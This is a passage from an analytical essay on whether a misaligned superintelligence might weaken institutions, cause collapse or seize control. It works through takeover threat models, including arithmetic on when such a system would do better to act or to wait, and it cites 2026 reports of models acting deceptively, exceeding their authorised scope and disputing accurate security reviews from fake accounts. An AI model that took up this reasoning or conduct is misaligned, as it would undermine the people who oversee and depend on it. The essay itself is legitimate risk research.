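The table leaves out a third possibility, in which the system makes people unlikely to stop it while the power stations and chip factories keep working. It would then have a 95 per cent chance of continuing in every row, which is higher than its chance after a collapse. A system that could control institutions would therefore have little reason to destroy them. It would choose a collapse only if it couldn't gain control, or if gaining control took too long.

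Waiting could also be better than acting early. Suppose the chance that machines can maintain themselves is 10 per cent now and will be 80 per cent in ten years. A system that broke institutions today would have about a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If it waited, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting the ten years and then a 76 per cent chance of surviving the collapse, or about 46 per cent overall. But if people had a 30 per cent chance of stopping it each year, waiting would give it only about a 2 per cent chance overall. It would then do better to act now, even though it would probably fail.

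Developers currently replace their best models within months. A model with a long-term goal would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share that goal, which is one reason to take the findings about GLM-5.3 seriously. A model that couldn't pass on its goal might make an early and clumsy attempt to weaken institutions, which would at least warn people.

Ordinary commercial automation would gradually make machines more self-sufficient. Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world in which AI systems already design and run factories and data centres, handle complicated lawsuits and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems before anything goes wrong. He thought that if every deep-learning system had turned against people in 2023, people would probably have been all right. But even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together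 eventually become able to take over, and people are safe because the systems don't try to. The automation that takes away workers' bargaining power would therefore also remove a superintelligence's main reason to keep society working.

### Would influential systems police one another?

Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make society more robust. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and nobody could easily undo the result, but that doesn't make it likely.

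The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might still be a faster or surer way to gain influence. The systems might expect people to eventually unite and take back what they had lost. The systems might also be able to seize people's property in the confusion, or people might give them more power, hoping the systems would end the crisis. Dai also doubted that the systems would need to coordinate closely. In the warlord era that followed President Yuan Shikai's death in 1916, many Chinese military commanders seized power in their own regions without a common plan. Dai thinks leaders today refrain from coups mainly because they would gain little that they don't already have.

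Ngo answered that systems that each had about as much power as a company would find it hard to cause a catastrophe together while others opposed them, but that it would be fairly easy if each had as much power as a country. He was uncertain which would apply, since that depends partly on how many powerful systems have good objectives and whether attack is easier than defence.

Rival systems could also do damage that all of them would prefer to avoid. Suppose ten systems can each gain 2 by weakening a regulator, and every time one of them does so, all ten lose 1 because the economy works less well. Each system ends up 1 better off by acting, whatever the others do. But if all ten act, each gains 2 and loses 10, which leaves it 8 worse off than if none had acted. The systems would need some institution of their own to prevent this.

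### Conquerors and divided societies

People who worry about a superintelligence often point to small groups that conquered much larger societies. Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec capital with a few hundred Spaniards. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Both exploited existing divisions. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, and the Incas had just been through a civil war. In 1644 a Chinese rebel army overthrew the Ming emperor in Beijing, and the Manchus then took the city after a Ming general let them through the Great Wall.

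These cases support the idea that a society's divisions can matter more than its size, but they are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs and Incas, and this had little to do with the Spaniards' planning. The Tlaxcalans were pursuing their own interests, and may have seen Cortés as a useful ally in their war. Failed expeditions also get less attention. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The conquerors had weapons and could call for reinforcements, whereas an AI system would start out on computers that people own. But a superintelligence would be much further ahead of people in planning than any conqueror was of the conquered.

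Successful conquerors usually kept the institutions that produced wealth. The Manchus kept China's civil service examinations, and the Spanish adapted the Inca system of compulsory labour to work their silver mines. The conquerors needed workers and taxpayers, and a superintelligence would too until machines could replace them.

The East India Company is probably a better comparison for a system with a misspecified objective. It was a trading company that answered to its shareholders, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, which by various estimates killed between 1 million and 10 million people. The tax system worked well enough for the company's purposes while the population starved. But the company depended on Indian soldiers and clerks and on the British Parliament, which gradually brought it under control, so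 it is a poor guide to how a ruler that depends on nobody would behave.

### Collapse or a stage before takeover

Carl Shulman began an exchange with Christiano in the comments on *What failure looks like* by complaining that the post misled readers about how its story ends. A Vox article had described the outcome as human irrelevance followed by a breakdown of society. Shulman thought the post should have made clear that by then all effective armies would be robotic, and that AI systems with bad goals would control them and take everything people owned.

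Christiano agreed that the post had understated the outcome. But he expected people to lose before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a straightforward war. He still thought it might happen through military leaders giving orders that no one follows, or through a total collapse of society. He also worried that talk of robot armies makes the problem sound too easy, because developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people even if the systems' goals were wrong in ways too complicated for people to recognise.

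Shulman then argued that intermediate outcomes are unstable and end either in repair, with the help of fairly reliable AI, or in a near-total loss of control. He could imagine a lasting mixture only between states. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control. Another commenter pointed out that partly reliable systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to build better ones, so repair works only if people can check the results.

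Christiano also expected any takeover to come soon after things went wrong, so on this view collapse is a short stage before takeover. In a later clarification, quoted by another commenter, he calls the pursuit of power by misaligned systems the main way the problem becomes permanent.

The comparison of the system's prospects suggests that this depends on whether machines can maintain themselves. If they can, people whose institutions have failed will face AI systems that still work, and takeover should follow quickly. If they can't, the collapse will disable the AI systems too, and people will have to rebuild without them. That outcome would be distinct from takeover, but a superintelligence is by definition good at planning and should see it coming. A less capable system is more likely to make this mistake. Rival systems, none strong enough to win, might also keep a society in disorder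 for years, as China's warlords did until 1928. A lasting collapse caused by a single superintelligence seems less likely than either of these or a takeover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect something worse than collapse. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction, because such a system would very likely pursue the wrong goals and AI won't stay near human ability for long. In Go, for example, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. On this view, a superintelligence would not need to wear down institutions gradually, and whether courts or markets failed first would make little difference to the outcome.

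In the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI at first needs people to keep power stations and factories running. How long that need lasts depends on how fast robots and chip factories can be built. Progress in Go is a poor guide to this, because a program can practise millions of games without building anything. If replacing people took ten years, the system would have reason to keep the economy going for most of that time, and people would have ten years to notice and act.

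## Whether societies would resist, and whether they could recover

People might not tolerate a system that harms them for ten years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that writers on gradual AI catastrophe have largely ignored how people would respond. He objects that the feedback in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues makes the danger worse, while strikes, laws or revolts that slow the harm hardly appear. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, but they only speed up the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution mainly to explain why automated security forces would prevent it.

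This means that R, the number of further failures each failure in a cascade causes, should fall as people see the damage and respond. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

### How people might change the outcome

People respond to what they believe AI is doing, and they may be mistaken, like depositors who empty a sound bank. If the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, it will still be angry at AI companies. People could therefore oppose AI well before it does any serious harm, or fail to oppose it when it causes harm that nobody connects with AI.

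Beliefs begin to matter politically when people organise around them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over rules for its use. He also expects a countermovement, in which people whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy to it.

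Early choices can also be hard to undo. The United States had more than twenty railway gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them standard. Jedlička thinks early decisions about how companies train and share AI models could last in the same way. This lock-in favours whoever acts first, so a strict early law might restrain AI for decades, but an early decision to run welfare payments through AI might also prove permanent.

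Countries also differ in how they control AI. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and China's ruling party controls both its use and the public debate about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that people would lose influence everywhere at once, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. These differences would also help contain a collapse, because a country with working courts and power stations could help a neighbour whose institutions had failed.

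Feelings towards AI could make people more or less likely to resist it. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. He contrasts such attachment with reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. Optimising a companion app for engagement would tend to make its users oppose switching it off, even if nobody designed the app to protect itself.

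Together, these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a rupture in society that the expectation of advanced AI causes before the AI exists. The response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone wouldn't qualify. A forecast of superintelligence could then alarm enough people to prevent it, which would break link 1 of the pathway. Jedlička doesn't say when this might happen, and cites Granovetter's threshold model as one reason such ruptures take people by surprise. His historical cases, which he offers as illustrations, show that the gradual scenarios leave out something important, but they don't show how often resistance succeeds.

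Resistance can also raise R by doing damage of its own. A government might crush a revolt and entrench the arrangement people were fighting, or a successful movement might turn on AI researchers. Jedlička cites the printing press as a technology that helped set off conflict. It spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the Thirty Years' War, in which millions died. In Barak's scenario, a backlash and hurried restrictions lead to an arms race.

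### Attempts at correction in 2026

The year's quickest official correction concerned driverless cars. Waymo, a robotaxi company, stopped using freeways in May after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. It began to return in July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), but the fault recurred. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, finding that its driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order covered only California, but within a week Waymo had paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

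The regulator acted even though the company could point to a good overall record, as the title of Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) indicates. It looked at what was happening on the roads as well as the headline figure, whereas nobody made a similar check on the imaginary benefits office. But the regulator also had unusual advantages. It had issued the company's permit, so it could change the terms without a trial. Anyone could film a car in the wrong place, and a clip of one trying to pass a police traffic break went viral. Passengers could take another route or another taxi.

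OpenAI acted at an even earlier stage when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Correction is easiest at this point, because no hospital or ministry relies on the model yet. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that a private company made it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and rivals had an incentive to press ahead. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

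The decision did not affect GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that this model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Among other things, it posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The fake comments matter more for the pathway than the cancelled launch does, because disputing an accurate warning interferes with efforts to correct the problem.

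Courts have moved much more slowly. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September alone, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026).

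Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. The states also warn of agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. They want financial penalties and a court order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values. Similar claims are now before nine state courts, including Florida's.

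*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that seven of the eight states' attorneys general are Republicans, and compares the suits with a 2023 action by 42 attorneys general against Meta. Meta agreed to a settlement over children's safety only in August 2026. If the OpenAI cases also take about three years, and the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, models will be able to complete tasks about 500 times as long by the time the cases end. The lawsuits could still change OpenAI's behaviour sooner, since a company may make concessions to avoid a trial.

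The broadest attempt came on 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. As Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition and quote the companies' leaders on the danger. Democrats had just won back control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI, so pressure now comes from both parties. A victory in court would restrain most of the leading American developers at once, but not their Chinese rivals. The Trump administration has declined to regulate on a large scale partly because it fears losing to China.

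This suit comes closest to Jedlička's social singularity, because it relies partly on expected harm that hasn't yet happened. But no court has ordered a developer to stop. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is hard to attribute the pause to the court case, because reports of OpenAI's agents attacking outside organisations were mounting at the same time. Overall, correction was fastest where people could see the fault and somebody already had the authority to act, and slowest for the most far-reaching request, which concerned the building of more capable systems.

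### Institutions that are weak or dependent

Opponents of AI need working institutions to turn to, and these may already be weak. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with American policy on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002. Average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy once they controlled for the preferences of the rich and of organised interest groups. Critics reply that the middle class and the rich agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. This is less reassuring for AI, because the owners of AI systems and the people those systems displace may well disagree.

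Institutions may also come to rely on the systems they are supposed to restrain. A regulator that uses a company's model to read the company's safety reports will tend to miss problems the model doesn't flag. A judge might hesitate to switch off a flawed system that hospitals rely on. California could take Waymo off the freeways overnight because people had other ways to travel. If driverless vehicles had carried most of the state's food, the same order would have left shops without food.

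Jedlička accepts part of this argument. Societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns against survivorship bias and sees no assurance that people would be as lucky with AI systems smarter than they are. His critique is therefore strongest for the early part of the pathway, when workers can still strike and courts can still order a shutdown without causing a disaster. But people may have the least reason to act at that stage, because the systems are performing well and most of the harm is still only predicted.

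### Severe disruption and irreversible collapse

If resistance failed and institutions collapsed, people might still rebuild them. Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse irreversible only if people could never recover from it. A failure to recover by a particular date, however late, doesn't prove that they never could. Recovery means regaining enough capacity for a viable future, even without restoring today's institutions or technology. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would keep the survivors from reorganising.

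For catastrophes that disrupt civilization as a whole, they write the chance of a permanent loss as

p = p_cat × (1 − Q)

where p_cat is the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe and Q is the chance that people then avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They don't estimate either number. If p_cat were 10 per cent, a Q of 95 per cent would put the chance of permanent loss at 0.5 per cent, while a Q of 50 per cent would put it at 5 per cent. Preparing to recover can therefore reduce the danger as much as preventing a catastrophe can.

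Sienicki and Sienicki caution that resistance and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A government that could not stop an AI system from damaging the power grid would also struggle to organise repairs. Recovery is therefore probably less likely after a catastrophe that wore down institutions than after an earthquake or a war that killed as many people but left capable officials in charge.

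### Past collapses

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, laws and specialists, all of which cost something to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves, and the treasure of Macedonia let Romans stop paying a direct tax in 167 BC. Centuries later, the empire was debasing its coins and taxing farmers heavily just to hold the territory it had, and some of its subjects saw little reason to defend it. A society in this position has few reserves for the next crisis, and ordinary people may find that a simpler order costs them less.

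AI could postpone this kind of collapse by making administration cheaper, though dependence on AI could make a later one worse.

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, puts more weight on inequality. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years and describes states as "Goliaths", hierarchies that rulers hold together largely by domination. In Kemp's account, as elites extract more wealth, they fight among themselves, corruption grows and the population becomes poorer and less healthy, until a drought, disease or invasion causes the state to collapse. He argues that many ordinary people did better afterwards. Skeletons suggest that Europeans grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. This may be partly because the smaller population had more land and cattle per person, so it doesn't mean that the fall was painless.

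Other scholars doubt that "collapse" is the right word for many of these events. In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, archaeologists and historians argue that the term confuses the end of a government with the end of a people. Maya kings in the southern lowlands stopped putting up monuments around the ninth century, but cities farther north flourished, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. A 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign of a population crash on Easter Island before Europeans arrived, though the island is often cited as a society that destroyed itself by felling its trees.

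Bryan Ward-Perkins, an archaeologist and historian of late Rome, warned in 2005 against taking such revisions too far. In Britain after Roman rule, people largely stopped using coins and making pottery on the wheel, and no longer built in brick and tile. Recovery could also be very slow. Greece lost writing for about four centuries after its Bronze Age palaces fell.

These cases support Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction, because people survived and rebuilt even after losing whole states and skills. They also give some support to the first half of the institutional pathway, since both Tainter and Kemp describe societies that weakened internally before an outside shock. But all these collapses were regional, and most people affected could feed themselves by farming. Today fewer than 2% of American workers farm, and those who do need fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. Tainter thought that a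 modern state could hardly collapse alone, because its neighbours would absorb or support it, so he thought the next collapse would be global. Kemp expects a future collapse to be much more harmful than past ones, partly because states now have nuclear weapons. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so we can't tell from past cases whether one would recover.

### Rebuilding a modern society

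The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), think people would probably rebuild even after enormous losses. If 99 per cent of the world's people died, about 80 million would remain, many times more than were alive when farming began. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it didn't depend on luck in one place. Survivors would also have crops that farmers had spent thousands of years improving, as well as books, tools and scrap metal. Most importantly, they would know that electricity and vaccines are possible.

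Societies have also kept their institutions or rebuilt their economies after terrible losses. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in a few years, yet kingdoms, courts and the Church kept functioning. West Germany's output passed its pre-war level within about a decade of Germany's defeat in 1945, though it had trained engineers and American aid to help.

MacAskill worries mainly about fuel, because early industry relied on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and later generations have burned much of it. If civilization collapsed through institutional breakdown, survivors would also lack skills that people had lost over years of relying on AI. If the manuals for a power station also existed only on servers, survivors could have all the necessary equipment without knowing how to use it. Printing the instructions would be a cheap precaution. Even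 without printed instructions, the loss of skill would probably delay recovery more than prevent it, since people have worked out how to build power stations before.

### If the system is still running

These arguments assume that the cause of the collapse has gone away. An earthquake ends, and an invading army eventually wants a population it can tax, but a superintelligence with a misspecified objective might keep pursuing it. It could take the fuel and transformers that survivors needed, and it would have the same reason as before to oppose courts and governments.

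Repeated interference could delay recovery for a surprisingly long time. Suppose survivors need 20 consecutive years without a serious setback to rebuild a working state, and each setback restarts the count. If each year has a probability q of passing without a setback, the expected time to rebuild is (1/q²⁰ − 1)/(1 − q) years.

| Yearly chance of a setback | Expected years to rebuild |
|---|---|
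| 0% | 20 |
| 5% | 36 |
| 10% | 72 |
| 20% | 429 |
| 30% | 4,174 |

To lengthen recovery from decades to millennia, the system would need to spoil people's work only about once every three or four years, without defeating them outright. The example is pessimistic, because real setbacks rarely destroy everything and survivors would learn to work out of the system's reach, for instance without networked computers. They might also get help from a region where the system had never taken hold, though that would be less likely if companies and governments everywhere had adopted the same system.

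A system could interfere for this long only if machines could supply and repair themselves. Otherwise it would break down too, and recovery would be more like recovery from past collapses. But for a system that could maintain itself, taking over might be easier than continually disrupting the survivors' work. Permanent collapse would therefore need a system capable enough to outlast human institutions but with no reason to replace them. A less intelligent system might fit this description better than a superintelligence. For example, an automated defence program might classify every attempt to restart the power grid as an attack and block it until someone found and shut down the computers it ran on.

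## The objection that the pathway is too speculative

Critics often dismiss this pathway as speculation because nobody has built a superintelligence and no global industrial society has ever collapsed. They can mean different things by "speculation". Some doubt that superintelligence is coming. Others accept that it might come but think the route to collapse has too many steps, lacks any precedent, or is too vague to test. Still others expect institutions to change too slowly for AI to overwhelm them, and some mainly object that the subject distracts people from the harm AI does today.

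### Whether superintelligence is coming

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, rejects link 1 most bluntly. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He thinks it would take many more innovations, not just larger language models. AI companies expect their models to work out the missing steps by improving themselves, an idea Newport calls a trope from the 1960s. He does expect harm, but "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example is the attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which he blames on OpenAI's reckless experiments with hacking agents.

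Training often gives models abilities that developers didn't know how to produce. Nobody at OpenAI could have written a program to refute an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, but the company trained a model that did. AI already speeds up AI research, too. Newport may still be right that AI won't help researchers with some missing step, but he doesn't identify one.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the idea's origin. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace current debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vernor Vinge's, and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debates. But an idea's origin is weak evidence of whether it is true. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, but many other fictional inventions have never been built.

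A more detailed case comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that self-improving systems would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

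1. A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. In 1960 a famous model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. A single bottleneck can hold back everything else. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
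4. Physical limits intervene. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Performance grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

Whether the fifth reason holds depends on how performance is measured. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR has since supplied one, the time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. But task length isn't the same as intelligence, and developers have also increased computing power exponentially.

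More importantly, the pathway doesn't need an intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence could arrive at a pace Thorstad would consider ordinary. Intelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity either. A system that outperformed the best negotiators, lawyers and planners at their jobs would count as superintelligent even if their abilities couldn't all be ranked on one scale.

Thorstad's argument therefore weakens link 4 more. If AI improves slowly, courts and legislatures have longer to learn what it does, and rival systems have longer to catch up. He similarly argues that, without explosive growth, it is harder to show that one system could dominate and that people need to act now to prevent an existential catastrophe.

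### A chain with many steps

Thorstad also asks people who make such arguments to explain how ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money and influencing people, would add up to an existential catastrophe. He points out that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short. Civilizational collapse would take less destruction, since a nuclear war could destroy governments and economies without ending humanity. But the pathway still needs all five links to hold. As an illustration rather than an estimate, if each link had a 50, 80 or 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 3, 33 or 59 per cent, respectively.

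Carlsmith applied the same method to his own argument about power-seeking AI in 2021. He multiplied six probabilities, each between 40 and 95 per cent, and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent, and Trump won the nomination the following year. One case can't discredit the method, because unlikely things happen. But a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should go up. People who estimate a long chain of steps tend to judge every step by what they know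 today, without allowing for what success at the earlier steps would show.

The links of the pathway may depend on one another in the same way. Suppose societies are equally likely to prove good or bad at controlling AI, and each link has a 90 per cent chance of holding if they are bad at it and a 10 per cent chance if they are good. Each link on its own then has a 50 per cent chance, but the whole chain has a chance of about 30 per cent, about ten times what multiplying the links' separate chances gives. One reason to expect such a connection is that a race between developers would bring superintelligence sooner, leave less time to get its objective right and encourage companies to give it wide access.

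Some links instead make others less likely to hold. A system with a badly wrong objective might do something alarming early on, after which nobody would trust it to run a ministry. If large-scale harm provokes the resistance that Jedlička expects, link 3 makes link 4 less likely.

Institutions could also fail in more than one way. AI systems might chase measured targets, destroy agreement on facts, end the economy's dependence on people or spread failures between institutions. If these four mechanisms were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 34 per cent, because 1 − 0.9⁴ is about 0.34. But they aren't independent, because none can lead to this kind of collapse unless someone first builds a superintelligence with a misspecified objective. If that has a 50 per cent chance and each mechanism then has an independent 20 per cent chance,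 each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 30 per cent. If the four always occurred together, it would be 10 per cent.

Both kinds of arithmetic are easy to misuse. A sceptic can make the chain look less likely by splitting its steps into smaller ones, and a believer can make collapse look more likely by counting one mechanism twice under different names. The calculations are more useful for finding which step two people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

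### Estimating without a precedent

Insurers can price the risk of house fires because houses burn down every year. Superintelligence has no comparable record, so researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions about the risk.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated the probability that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Other groups answered versions of the question that specified a loss of control over AI or a limit of 100 years.

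The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public in May and June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

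| Respondents | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control over AI | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
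| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The medians don't show how widely researchers disagree. In the 2023 survey, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment above 10 per cent, depending on the question. Among well-known researchers, Yann LeCun considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero and Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

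The answers also depend on the wording in ways they shouldn't. Researchers gave a higher median probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens it. The survey's organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. The typical answer is therefore stable, but people can give stable answers to a question they have no good way of answering.

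The most alarming figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts saw one another's reasons between rounds and could revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations take no extra precautions. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance, an average of 21.5 per cent, or 12 per cent if organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions.

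A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. These outcomes differ greatly in severity. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did over $100 billion of damage without bringing down the American government. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of at most 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also note that AI specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried. They found the sharpest disagreement about risks without historical base rates, including misalignment and the centralisation of power.

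None of these surveys estimated how likely institutions are to collapse while most people survive. Saeri and colleagues included the collapse of democracy in their definition, but combined it with deaths and financial losses. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest. Its median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But an authoritarian state may still collect taxes and run courts. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent of researchers said the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. People can be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so this figure doesn't show how likely they thought it was.

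Asking language models doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the 2023 question, and more expensive models generally gave higher figures. These models learned from what people have written about AI risk and tend to share one another's errors, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

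Engineers faced a similar problem when they estimated the risk of nuclear meltdowns before any large commercial reactor had melted down. A 1975 American study broke accidents into smaller failures, such as stuck valves and burst pipes, and combined their probabilities to estimate about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Critics said the figure was far too certain, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. But the study had also identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both contributed to that accident. Breaking an unprecedented event into parts was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating its overall probability.

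The same approach works for the five links, because there is evidence on bank runs, oil states, flash crashes and welfare scandals, even though there is none on superintelligence. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the probability of collapse, including one very close to zero.

### Scenarios that fit any evidence

Ngo lost confidence in part of Christiano's account because he found it too vague, and a stricter critic could say the same of most of this pathway. The critic could argue that its proponents can explain a rise in crime as AI undermining the police and a fall in recorded crime as AI manipulating the figures, so neither result tests the theory.

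The mechanisms lead to different predictions, which people can test if they decide in advance what to look for and don't rely on figures that the AI systems produce.

| Mechanism | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces misspecified objectives | New models behave worse when they believe nobody is grading them, even after safety training | Successive generations behave the same whether or not they believe anyone is grading them |
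| Measured targets replace real purposes | Official figures improve while visits to randomly chosen households find people worse off | Independent checks keep agreeing with the figures after an agency automates |
| AI destroys agreement on facts | In year-long trials, repeated conversations produce large, lasting shifts | Shifts fade as quickly after 50 conversations as after one |
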